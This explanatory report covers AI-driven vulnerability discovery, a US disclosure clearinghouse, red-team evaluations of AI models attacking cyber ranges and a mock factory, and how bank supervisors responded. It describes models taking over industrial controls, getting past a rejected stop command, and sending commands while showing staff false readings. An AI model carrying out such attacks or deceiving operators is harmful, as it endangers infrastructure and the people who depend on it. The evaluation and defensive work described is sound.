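The next step is to search for duplicate reports, which matters more when many organisations use the same few models to examine the same software. Kendall Bean, who leads a team at Idaho National Laboratory that helps CISA with disclosure, explained in *Insights into the CVD Process* (2026) that analysts compare a new report with the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and with their own old cases. Gold Eagle has to do this for far more reports. The utility sends nothing further at this stage, and officials have not explained whether it would learn that someone else had reported the flaw first.

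Validation means confirming that the flaw is real. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that software, including AI, will analyse and rank the reports before they reach the CERT Coordination Center for possible disclosure. Moussouris doubts that the center has enough analysts for a programme of this size, and reports could wait weeks or months without more money. Dan Lorenc, who heads the security firm Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is out of date, because users of Mythos and similar models have become much better at filtering them out. Anthropic's scan of open-source software partly supports him, but the model's severity ratings were less reliable, so the clearinghouse still has to work out which flaws are urgent.

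CISA and the CERT Coordination Center already rank vulnerabilities by a shared method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts them by urgency without giving each a numerical score. Their ranking determines which cases the coordinators handle first, but not what the utility should repair first. Moussouris argues that no single patching order from a central body can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. The utility knows, for example, whether the pump login also protects a chemical dosing system.

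If the coordinators accept the case, an analyst puts the utility in touch with the vendor through VINCE. The vendor receives the technical details and works with the analysts to judge the risk. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the utility hears about significant changes in the case but not what the vendor has told CISA in confidence. If the vendor does not answer, or refuses to set a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, even without a patch. Publication puts pressure on the vendor but also exposes every utility that uses the product.

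The vendor then writes the patch. CISA may arrange for customers to obtain, test and install it before the public learns of the flaw. The utility receives the patch or, if there is none, advice on limiting the danger, such as blocking outside access to the login page. The utility decides when to act and does not have to tell Gold Eagle whether it has installed the patch, so officials could count a patch as a success while the pumps still run the old software.

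### What Gold Eagle adds to existing channels

In coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the vendor about a flaw in confidence so that the vendor can release a patch before the flaw is made public. This does not need a government clearinghouse, and the CERT Coordination Center has helped finders and vendors do it since 1988. Gold Eagle adds a way to handle reports in bulk, an attempt to divide up the scanning, and a ranking that covers several industries.

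An incident report tells the authorities about an attack or failure that has already happened, whereas a vulnerability report describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit. If the utility finds that a stranger has used the pump login, it may have to report an incident as well. Wiley notes that incident reports still go through the existing channels, and a submission to Gold Eagle does not replace them.

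The private sector has set up its own coordination programmes. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. Chainguard's Athena has Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase among its partners, and IBM and Red Hat offer a commercial service called Lightwell. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies were already doing the job well and that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with operators. CISA said that Gold Eagle would supplement private efforts, but it is still unclear how the programmes will work together. Lorenc expects that people who find flaws will need a flowchart to know whom to tell and in what order.

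Gold Eagle will probably help least with reducing duplicate scanning, because it can only coordinate its own participants. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like and reporting flaws to the software's maintainers. Moussouris thinks a more realistic aim is to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans. The case for using the clearinghouse to warn operators is stronger. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting, and operators often do not know how a flaw in shared code affects their own equipment. Lorenc, who is sceptical about other parts of the plan, considers it "a really important role for the government" to tell people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it.

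### Why operators patch slowly

Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. It also reports that the security firm Mandiant found in March that patches came an average of seven days after attacks began. So even an operator that installs every patch the day it appears would be exposed for a time.

Most operators take much longer to install a patch. An office computer can restart overnight, but a computer that controls a turbine or a treatment plant may have to run without a break for months. Staff usually wait for a maintenance window, a planned period when they can stop the equipment safely. The supplier of the control system may first have to confirm that the patch will not disrupt its software. An operator that installs the patch without this approval could lose the supplier's support or, worse, accidentally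 shut down the process. Where possible, engineers also test the patch on spare equipment. Some industrial systems have no patch because they are one of a kind or too old, so the operator can only cut them off from other networks or watch them more closely.

The delay is also common outside industrial plants. Organisations fully repaired 38% of vulnerabilities in 2024 and a smaller share in 2025, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as cited by the security vendor Tenable. Tenable has an interest in the problem because it sells products for managing vulnerabilities, but the figure comes from Verizon.

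Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, caused a rush to patch in October 2026. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The head of Cloudflare said his company had seen thousands of attempts to exploit them in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. The patch came out on October 21, and on October 26 CISA gave federal agencies three days to install it.

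Finding every affected machine was a large part of the work, because PHP is often built into other products and an organisation may not know it is there. Some machines ran old versions of PHP that no longer received updates. CISA advised anyone who could not update to take the affected systems offline. A utility could take a bill-payment page offline, but could hardly do the same with a screen that operators need to run the plant.

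The number of attempts was also a poor guide to the immediate damage. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reported that the security firm CrowdStrike had seen probing and failed attacks by October 23 but no successful ones, because an attacker had to adapt the method to each target's setup. An operator with limited time needs this kind of information as much as it needs the severity score, which was 9.2 out of 10 for both flaws.

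### A hypothetical backlog

Suppose a utility learns of 60 validated flaws a month, each with a patch, and can install 15 patches a month. Its backlog grows by 45 a month and reaches 270 after six months. Suppose also that attackers already exploit 6 of each month's 60 flaws, and that an outsider could easily reach and exploit another 12, though no attacks on those are known. The other 42 are in systems with no direct connection to the internet.

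If the utility installs patches in the order they arrive, each month's batch takes four months. After six months, it has finished the first batch and half of the second. A flaw from the third month is not patched until the ninth month at the earliest, even if attackers are already using it. If the utility instead ranks the flaws by how easily attackers can exploit them, each month it can install all 6 of the most urgent patches and 9 of the next 12.

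| Hypothetical flaws after six months | Received | Waiting, in order of arrival | Waiting, ranked by exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit them | 36 | 27 | 0 |
| Easy to reach and exploit, no known attacks | 72 | 54 | 18 |
| No direct connection to the internet | 252 | 189 | 252 |
| Total | 360 | 270 | 270 |

The calculation assumes that every patch takes the same effort and that urgent flaws are spread evenly through each batch. Ranking does not change the total, but it removes the most dangerous flaws from the queue. However, the utility never patches anything in the last group, so an intruder who gets in by another route, such as a stolen password, could move through those systems easily. A flaw can also suddenly become urgent if someone publishes a method of attack, so the utility has to keep revising its list.

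The utility needs more staff time or fewer separate jobs to stop the backlog from growing. One vendor update often fixes several flaws. If each update fixed four on average, 15 updates would fix all 60. A clearinghouse could help by encouraging vendors to combine less urgent fixes in time for planned maintenance, though operators would have to tell it their maintenance dates.

Federal agencies already have to rank flaws in a similar way. On June 10, CISA (2026) ordered them to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* lists four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. The directive shortened the deadline for the most urgent repairs to three days.

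The directive does not bind private operators, but CISA "strongly encouraged" them to adopt the same approach, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* (2026) passed the criteria on to water utilities the next day. Moussouris points out that at least two of the four criteria depend on the organisation's own circumstances. An operator therefore cannot apply them without an accurate list of its equipment and how it is connected.

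### What small operators can manage

A small operator faces the same flaws with fewer people. To scan its own systems, it needs a suitable model, someone who can run the tests without disturbing live equipment, and in some cases the vendor's permission. It also needs time to check the findings. If a town's water company had 60 unchecked findings a month and each took two hours to check, a single technician would spend three 40-hour weeks on them and have about one week left to install patches and do everything else.

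A clearinghouse that checks reported flaws could therefore help small operators more than large ones. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information could "level the playing field" for municipalities and other small operators that cannot find and respond to new vulnerabilities themselves. But Gold Eagle will not install the patches, and a longer list of confirmed flaws could add to a small company's backlog.

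The federal help in Executive Order 14409 is mostly for tools. Besides helping small operators get them, CISA had to set up or expand services that improve AI-enabled defences. Under Section 2(e), the White House budget office had to look for grant money for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. A small hospital would hardly benefit from that directly, since it is short of people to fix flaws.

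California announced its AI Cyber Defense Program on August 10, 2026. According to Wiley, it is meant to help detect vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure. As described, the program comes closer to providing what small operators lack, because strengthening a network can reduce the danger from equipment that nobody can patch. Its value to a small utility will depend on whether the state provides skilled staff or only software and advice. New York's financial regulator recommended that the firms it supervises consider whether they need to find and repair flaws faster, but it did not propose a programme to help them.

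A small operator can also shift some of the work to its suppliers. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* suggests that, before buying from a vendor, utilities check how it accepts and publishes reports of flaws. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help with equipment already in the plant, and a town with only one possible supplier has little bargaining power.

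### Whether 30 days is enough

A government that gets a powerful model 30 days before other organisations may find far more flaws than anyone can fix in that time. CISA normally gives even an unresponsive vendor 45 days before it publishes a flaw. A power station that stops for maintenance once a year would probably install no patches during those 30 days.

However, the 30 days limit the government's head start and are not a deadline for repairs. Repairs can continue while the partners use the model and after its public release, and Gold Eagle has no closing date for a case. The weakness is that the partners have no guaranteed head start of their own. A developer could release a model before many of the flaws it had found were patched, and attackers could then use the model to find the same flaws.

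A 90-day wait, as in the earlier draft of the order, would give vendors time to finish more patches, and banks and telecoms companies time to install many of them. But the power station that shuts down only once a year would gain little from the extra 60 days. It would benefit more from learning quickly which of its systems are vulnerable, so that it can block outside access to them until the next shutdown.

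### The fear that agencies will keep flaws for themselves

Intelligence agencies have a reason to leave some flaws unpatched. The NSA can use a flaw in a foreign network's equipment to break in until the vendor patches it, but the same equipment may run in American hospitals and power stations. The United States uses an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it secret. The order gives the NSA a consulting role in Gold Eagle, and the Department of Defense is one of the clearinghouse's partners, so a company might fear that its report will help spies instead of the vendor.

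CISA's disclosure policy largely resolves this question for ordinary reports. Under the policy, which cites Section 5.4 of the Vulnerability Equities Process charter, the vulnerability reports it covers do not go to the members of that process for a decision. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA said in August that its disclosure programme would keep its established standards after the launch of Gold Eagle. A report that becomes a case in VINCE should therefore have the same protection as before.

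It is less clear what happens to a report that Gold Eagle receives but does not send on to VINCE. The policy also covers only reports that CISA collects, while the order requires the clearinghouse to discover vulnerabilities itself. If the NSA found a flaw while testing a covered frontier model during the 30 days, that flaw would not obviously count as a report to CISA, and the NSA might be free to argue for withholding it. There is no public evidence that any agency has withheld a flaw in this way, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if one did.

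The government could remove much of the doubt by publishing a rule that every flaw submitted to Gold Eagle goes to the vendor, whichever agency sees it first. Until then, an operator can protect itself by reporting each flaw to the vendor and the government at the same time, so that an agency cannot keep it secret from the vendor. This does not help with flaws that only the agency has found.

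## Testing AI models under the conditions of power grids and other industrial plants

General test scores are a poor guide to how an AI model would behave in an electricity company's control room, so researchers have begun to test models on simulated networks, mock factories and grid software. Some tests measure whether a model could attack an industrial system, and others whether an operator could trust a model used inside one. Most published results concern attacks. The US Energy Department has built two platforms that utilities can use to test models, but it does not appear to have published results from either.

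### What a general evaluation leaves out

Most general evaluations give a model problems in text or code and mark the answers. In a plant, the right answer also depends on physical limits. Suppose a model advises a water company to run a pump that fills a tank 400 cubic metres an hour faster than customers empty it. If the tank has room for 200 cubic metres, it will overflow after half an hour. Running the pump for 20 minutes would be safe but running it for 40 would not, and evaluators cannot mark the advice correctly if the test leaves out how much room the tank has.

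Response time matters too. North American grids run at 60 cycles a second, and the relays that protect a line from a short circuit commonly act within a few cycles. A language model that takes three seconds, or 180 cycles, to answer could not do the relay's job however good its answer was, but it might still help an engineer plan next week's maintenance.

Old equipment can react badly to an otherwise harmless mistake. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt a service. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions, might cause the same interruption while trying to list the devices on a network.

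Control-room staff also follow set procedures, such as confirming that a line is dead before a crew touches it. A model could propose a switching sequence that is electrically sound but skips that check, so a tester would have to assess the order of the steps as well as the final state of the grid. This became a practical concern when NREL, a federal energy laboratory, proposed a language model called eGridGPT to support decisions in grid control rooms.

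EPRI Journal, the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute, advises utilities to check an open model's performance and robustness on industry-specific tests if they want to run it on their own computers.

### Simulated attacks on networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed series of attack tests. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. According to AISI, experts build each range from computers, services and vulnerabilities that form a chain, and the attack begins with the intruder already inside the network.

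One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, models a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder. The attacker has to get through ordinary office technology before reaching the controls. The third, Zero Energy, is the newest and best defended.

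| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
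| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In early tests on the Cooling Tower range, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck in the office part, so their failures did not show how skilled they were with industrial controls. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This shows that the attack is possible, but its reliability remains very uncertain, because a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce that result.

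The two versions had the same product name, which matters to an operator because a test result applies to the version tested and may not hold after an update. AISI points out that a later version of a model can change the estimate of what AI can do.

Cooling Tower and The Last Ones were also easier to attack than a well-run company network because they had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI responded with Zero Energy and published the results on December 1, 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range has stronger security and that its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

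AISI's Zero Energy cyber range imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Despite its name, it does not imitate a power company. The model started without a login and had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research systems' main administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. Both devised and tested new techniques, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

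However, a misconfiguration made the attack easier. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, according to AISI, it gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They could pretend to be connecting from inside the network and bypass the outer machines. The results therefore show what the models can do once past the perimeter, but are much weaker evidence that they could get past it. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network.

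For a plant operator, the larger gap is that Zero Energy has no controllers, physical process or old equipment. AISI appears to have published no industrial result since the one on Cooling Tower in May. Its latest evidence concerns the office network, which many intruders would have to pass through to reach a plant, and the danger there has clearly grown.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He did not think the test proved that they could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He expected open models to roughly match these capabilities during 2027, and advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

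The NCSC's advice to patch "within hours" suits offices better than plants that have to wait for planned maintenance. A plant operator can more easily follow the advice to cut unnecessary internet connections and to rehearse isolating and recovering its systems.

### Tests on industrial equipment

The consultancy Booz Allen went further than AISI by using real industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a mock factory in a Virginia laboratory with hundreds of devices, including controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers told the models where the network's boundaries were but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last one they took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the perimeter into the control zone in just over 16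 minutes.

The attacks depended on details that an office network would not contain. One model found a protective relay that sent the same unanswered request every second, and worked out how to impersonate the device the request was meant for. Another found a gateway with open connections to 14 industrial devices, and worked out that it could send them commands while showing false readings to the staff.

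A controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting once prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often got around such obstacles, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' own protocols. An operator that has replaced its default passwords would therefore be a harder target than the mock factory. A person also had to approve every physical action, so the test did not show the models causing damage unsupervised. Eight successes in one laboratory show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would fail in real plants. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, which may give it a commercial interest in the findings.

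The security company Frenos ran a larger but less realistic study. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, it put ten models through 16,980 tests, including 2,520 in which it asked for a complete plan of attack on an industrial system. The rest were 13,884 individual decisions and 576 simulated runs. Frenos supplied information about the targets, and the models had to put the steps together.

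The three best models produced a workable plan in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best foreign open model did so in 36.2% and the best American open model in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so a utility cannot tell which ones it should worry about. Yeni Şafak describes the top three as leading commercial models, but Sabin writes that three others, which the researchers also considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts.

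Frenos acknowledged that the models sometimes left critical steps out of their plans or assumed access that they did not have, and that the study did not show the models could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. However, the study used a simple set-up to guide the models, and better tools might have raised their scores. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on the programmable controllers that water utilities use.

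There is less evidence from real attacks. The industrial security firm Dragos reported in May that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a route to the controls, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them. According to Help Net Security, attackers also disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states over about six months in 2026, though nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI. Physical damage by AI has so far been shown only in the laboratory.

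### The Mjölnir testbed

An AI model that is no use to a hacker can still be dangerous in a control room, because it may give bad advice or be manipulated by an outsider. The Energy Department's cybersecurity office, CESER, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026 to examine these risks. CESER (2026) describes it as a platform for testing models that support energy operations, planning and grid management.

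A test begins when a user uploads a model. CESER intends the platform for electric utilities, grid operators, makers of energy technology, AI suppliers, laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations", but its announcement does not define "qualified". Uploading suits a utility that built its own forecasting model or a supplier that wants to check a product. It is less suitable for a utility that rents a frontier model over the internet, because only the developer has a copy of the model.

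The user then runs a set of attacks against the model. CESER does not name the attacks, but says they aim to manipulate the model's behaviour or extract private information from it. For example, an attacker might slightly alter the temperature readings that a model uses to predict electricity demand, or query a model repeatedly to learn about customers whose records were in its training data.

The platform measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails. Users can also see the effect on the energy application, which is the most useful part for an operator because the same size of error may be trivial in one task and serious in another.

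Finally, users can compare models under the same tests and see which is most robust, and by how much. Suppose two models predict demand on a grid that needs 10,000 megawatts:

| Hypothetical forecasting model | Usual error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% (200 megawatts) | 9% (900 megawatts) |
| B | 3% (300 megawatts) | 4% (400 megawatts) |

Model A does better on an ordinary accuracy test. A grid operator that keeps 500 megawatts in reserve might still prefer model B, because model B's error under attack stays within the reserve. But the comparison covers only the attacks tested, and model A might do better under a different one.

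The announcement contains no results, and CESER does not appear to have published any since. Outsiders do not know which models users have uploaded or how many failed. Confidential testing may encourage suppliers to take part, but each utility then has to repeat the tests or rely on what a supplier chooses to reveal. Mjölnir also sets no pass mark, and the announcement does not require utilities to test a model before using it.

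### Stormbreaker and tests of AI agents

In July, CESER (2026) announced a second platform, Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and AI agents. Standard benchmarks make comparison easy by giving many models the same fixed problems. But a model's performance also depends on its instructions, the system around it and the tools it can use, so a model that does well with one set of tools may fail with another.

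Stormbreaker offers two ways to study this. In "configuration transfer", the user changes one or more parts of the set-up and measures the effect. For instance, a utility could keep the same model and grid but change the tool the model uses to read alarms. In "limit discovery", the user makes a task harder until the model fails. The utility might start with one faulty line and add faults until the model can no longer identify the cause. The result shows staff when to stop relying on the model, which an average score would not.

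Operators can use Stormbreaker to study both defence and attack, so it partly overlaps with AISI's ranges. The NSA's classified tests also measure models' ability to attack, but the public cannot know whether they include industrial equipment. CESER has announced no results from Stormbreaker, but it invites organisations to contact it about demonstrations and collaboration.

Another federal programme tests AI defences before utilities depend on them. NLR (formerly NREL) attacks AI models in its ARIES Cyber Range to find their weaknesses. The models are meant to detect and limit attacks on groups of small power sources, such as solar installations. The research arm of the rural electric cooperatives' association takes part, which brings in operators that could seldom afford such tests alone.

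### What operators would have to supply

A realistic grid test needs a network model, which describes the lines, substations and generators and how power flows between them. Operators hold the accurate network models, as well as the event logs that record when alarms sounded, breakers opened and staff responded. Without these logs, testers have to invent faults, and may make them less messy than real ones. Operators have reason to hesitate to share this data, because a detailed network model could show an attacker where to strike.

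In a project to detect and locate attacks on the grid, researchers had to collect, clean and organise raw records before machine-learning models could use them (Sandia Lab News, 2026). Anyone who builds a test from several utilities' logs will have to do the same, since each utility may name its equipment differently.

Engineers then have to judge the answers. If a utility tests a model on 200 fault scenarios and two engineers each spend half an hour on every answer, the marking alone takes 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. The engineers might have to repeat much of this work if the model changes. EPRI plans to run evaluations with its member utilities, which would spread the work among them. These evaluations will also measure trust and the effect on operations.

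Even a careful simulation leaves doubt about how a model will perform in the live system. If a model makes no dangerous error in 300 realistic scenarios, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten dangerous recommendations a day if it makes 1,000. This estimate holds only if the scenarios resemble what the plant will face. A simulation built from old drawings will miss a valve that has since been replaced, and simulations cannot reproduce how tired night-shift operators would respond to a confidently worded but mistaken suggestion.

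An operator can reduce doubt about how a model will perform by running it beside the live system without letting it control anything. Staff can then compare its advice with their own decisions under real conditions. They still cannot see what would have happened if they had followed that advice, and serious faults may be too rare to appear during the trial. A sensible next step is to give the model a small task whose effects staff can easily reverse.

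### Reliability standards and exercises

The electricity industry already has rules for changing software. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the main grid, and in the United States they become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The cybersecurity standards focus on computers whose failure or misuse could harm the main grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that opens breakers would clearly meet that definition, but one that forecasts next week's demand probably would not. The standards do not cover water utilities or most local distribution lines.

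CIP-010, the standard on changes, is strictest for the control systems that could do the most harm. Where technically feasible, the company has to test a software change before putting it into service and record how the test system differed from the live one. It also has to check, where it can, that the software is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. These rules would cover a new AI model on such a control computer. But the test only checks that the change does not weaken security protections such as access controls, so a model could pass and still give dangerous advice.

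If a supplier runs a model on its own computers, it could replace the model overnight without changing any software at the utility, so nothing would trigger the utility's test. The two versions of Mythos Preview show how much a model can change under the same product name.

Another standard, CIP-013, requires companies to plan for the risks of buying equipment and software for their more important control systems. The plan must cover how suppliers report incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the company verifies software, and how it controls suppliers' remote access. The standard does not specifically require suppliers to announce new model versions or share the results of attacks on the model. A utility could ask for both in its contracts, and a Mjölnir comparison would be useful evidence. But the standard binds the utility, not the supplier, and a large AI developer may refuse the terms.

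These rules therefore apply to some AI models only because the models are software. By late 2026, neither NERC nor FERC appeared to have set a test specifically for AI models, and use of CESER's platforms remained voluntary.

NERC also runs the industry's information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC, and keeps it separate from the staff who enforce the standards. A utility could use the centre to warn others that a model misreads a certain kind of alarm. This would fit naturally with the centre's work on threats, although it has no known programme for collecting reports of AI model failures.

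Every two years the centre organises GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and public authorities respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid. GridEx tests people and their plans, not AI models, but it includes the human defenders that AISI's ranges lack. If the organisers used a recorded AI attack as a scenario, they could find out whether a control room would notice it within 16 minutes.

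## How financial supervisors have involved banks

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, financial supervisors could involve banks without a new law because they already had the power to demand information from a bank, inspect its computer systems and order repairs. Over the next few months, American officials privately warned the heads of large banks, British authorities issued a joint statement, and the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks for written plans. These steps created few new legal duties, but a bank can seldom safely ignore its own supervisor.

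### Why a supervisor's request carries weight

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Elizabeth McCaul (2024), then a member of its supervisory board, listed the ECB's standing tools as continuous monitoring, on-site inspections, targeted reviews of outsourcing, and follow-up of individual cyber incidents. The ECB uses inspectors' findings in a yearly review, in which it scores each bank and sets how much capital the bank must hold.

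The ECB can also order a bank to correct a weakness, an order it calls a qualitative measure. It imposed new measures on 78 banks in 2026, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026), though these covered all kinds of weakness, not only computer security. Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board, said that the ECB follows up more intensively on more serious shortcomings.

If a bank ignores a supervisor's request to install urgent patches faster, the supervisor may be unable to punish it for that alone. But the supervisor can send inspectors, who may find that slow patching breaches an existing rule, and then order the bank to fix the problem. The bank would then have to patch faster anyway, and would have a worse record. A water utility that declines to report flaws to Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, does not face a similar process of inspection and orders.

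### The meeting at the US Treasury

On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they had called in the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important because trouble at one of them could damage the wider financial system.

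Bloomberg's account of the meeting relied on unnamed people, but Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed on television that it took place. *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, quotes him as saying Bessent "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. The fuller accounts of the meeting are second-hand.

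Officials reportedly wanted the banks to know the risks of Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. The reports mention no instruction to run tests or return results, and the Treasury did not supply the model. JPMorgan Chase already had access as a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. By mid-May, large American banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

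American Banker's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* reported in May that the three main US federal banking agencies had not yet issued public guidance comparable to that in Britain or the euro area. These agencies are the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

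By October the same agencies were asking banks much more precise questions. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that officials wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether AI agents helped to defend their networks. They also asked how staff approve and monitor an agent's actions, whether the bank can trace the agent's decisions afterwards, and how the bank would shut the agent down. The agencies declined to comment, so this account rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, officials can now compare the ways many banks use competing models, which no single developer can do.

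### The British joint statement

The Bank of England worked first through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body it convenes. The group discussed Mythos on April 22 and declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Because the group's members include large financial firms, the industry was partly assessing itself.

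Three weeks later, on May 15, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a more urgent joint statement to the firms they regulate. In the text on the FCA's website, they warned that current frontier models can already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. They said firms should be able to rank and fix more vulnerabilities more quickly, track open-source and other outside software, and recover quickly from an attack. They also told firms to consider AI-enabled defences and check whether they had suitable insurance.

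The authorities set no deadline, requested no written plans and offered no access to models. A note at the end of the statement says it "is not intended to introduce new expectations". *United Kingdom* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, still describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. After the statement, a bank that leaves an obsolete system exposed would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned.

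The governor of the Bank of England also asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on the weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. Anthropic agreed, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). In a briefing, supervisors learn only what the developer chooses to tell them, which is less than they can demand from a bank.

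### The ECB's request for action plans

The ECB acted later but asked for more. Francesco Canepa of Reuters reported that in mid-April its supervisors were gathering information about Mythos and preparing to question banks. In May Frank Elderson, the supervisory board's vice-chair, said that euro-area banks had no access to the model and that this was "not an excuse for inaction".

On July 7 the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the 110 banks it directly supervises (the number is from Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Buch told each bank to assess the threat without delay and submit an action plan by October 31. The plan had to contain concrete measures, the money and staff for them, the people responsible, and a timetable.

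In the short term, the ECB wanted banks to patch vulnerabilities faster, improve their monitoring, and check whether their technology suppliers could keep up. It advised them to start with internet-facing systems. Longer-term measures included replacing technology that its makers no longer support and rehearsing recovery from a fast attack or the loss of a cloud service. Banks could use AI tools to scan for flaws if they first assessed the risks and kept people in control. The ECB did not ask any bank to test a particular frontier model.

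Buch based the request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance. She also told banks to deal with the problems that supervisors had already found in inspections and in a 2024 stress test of how banks would respond to and recover from a cyberattack.

Each bank's supervisory team will discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB will also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. To free up bank staff, it postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to other inspections case by case. The same specialists often answer supervisors' questions and fix systems, so more oversight can slow repairs.

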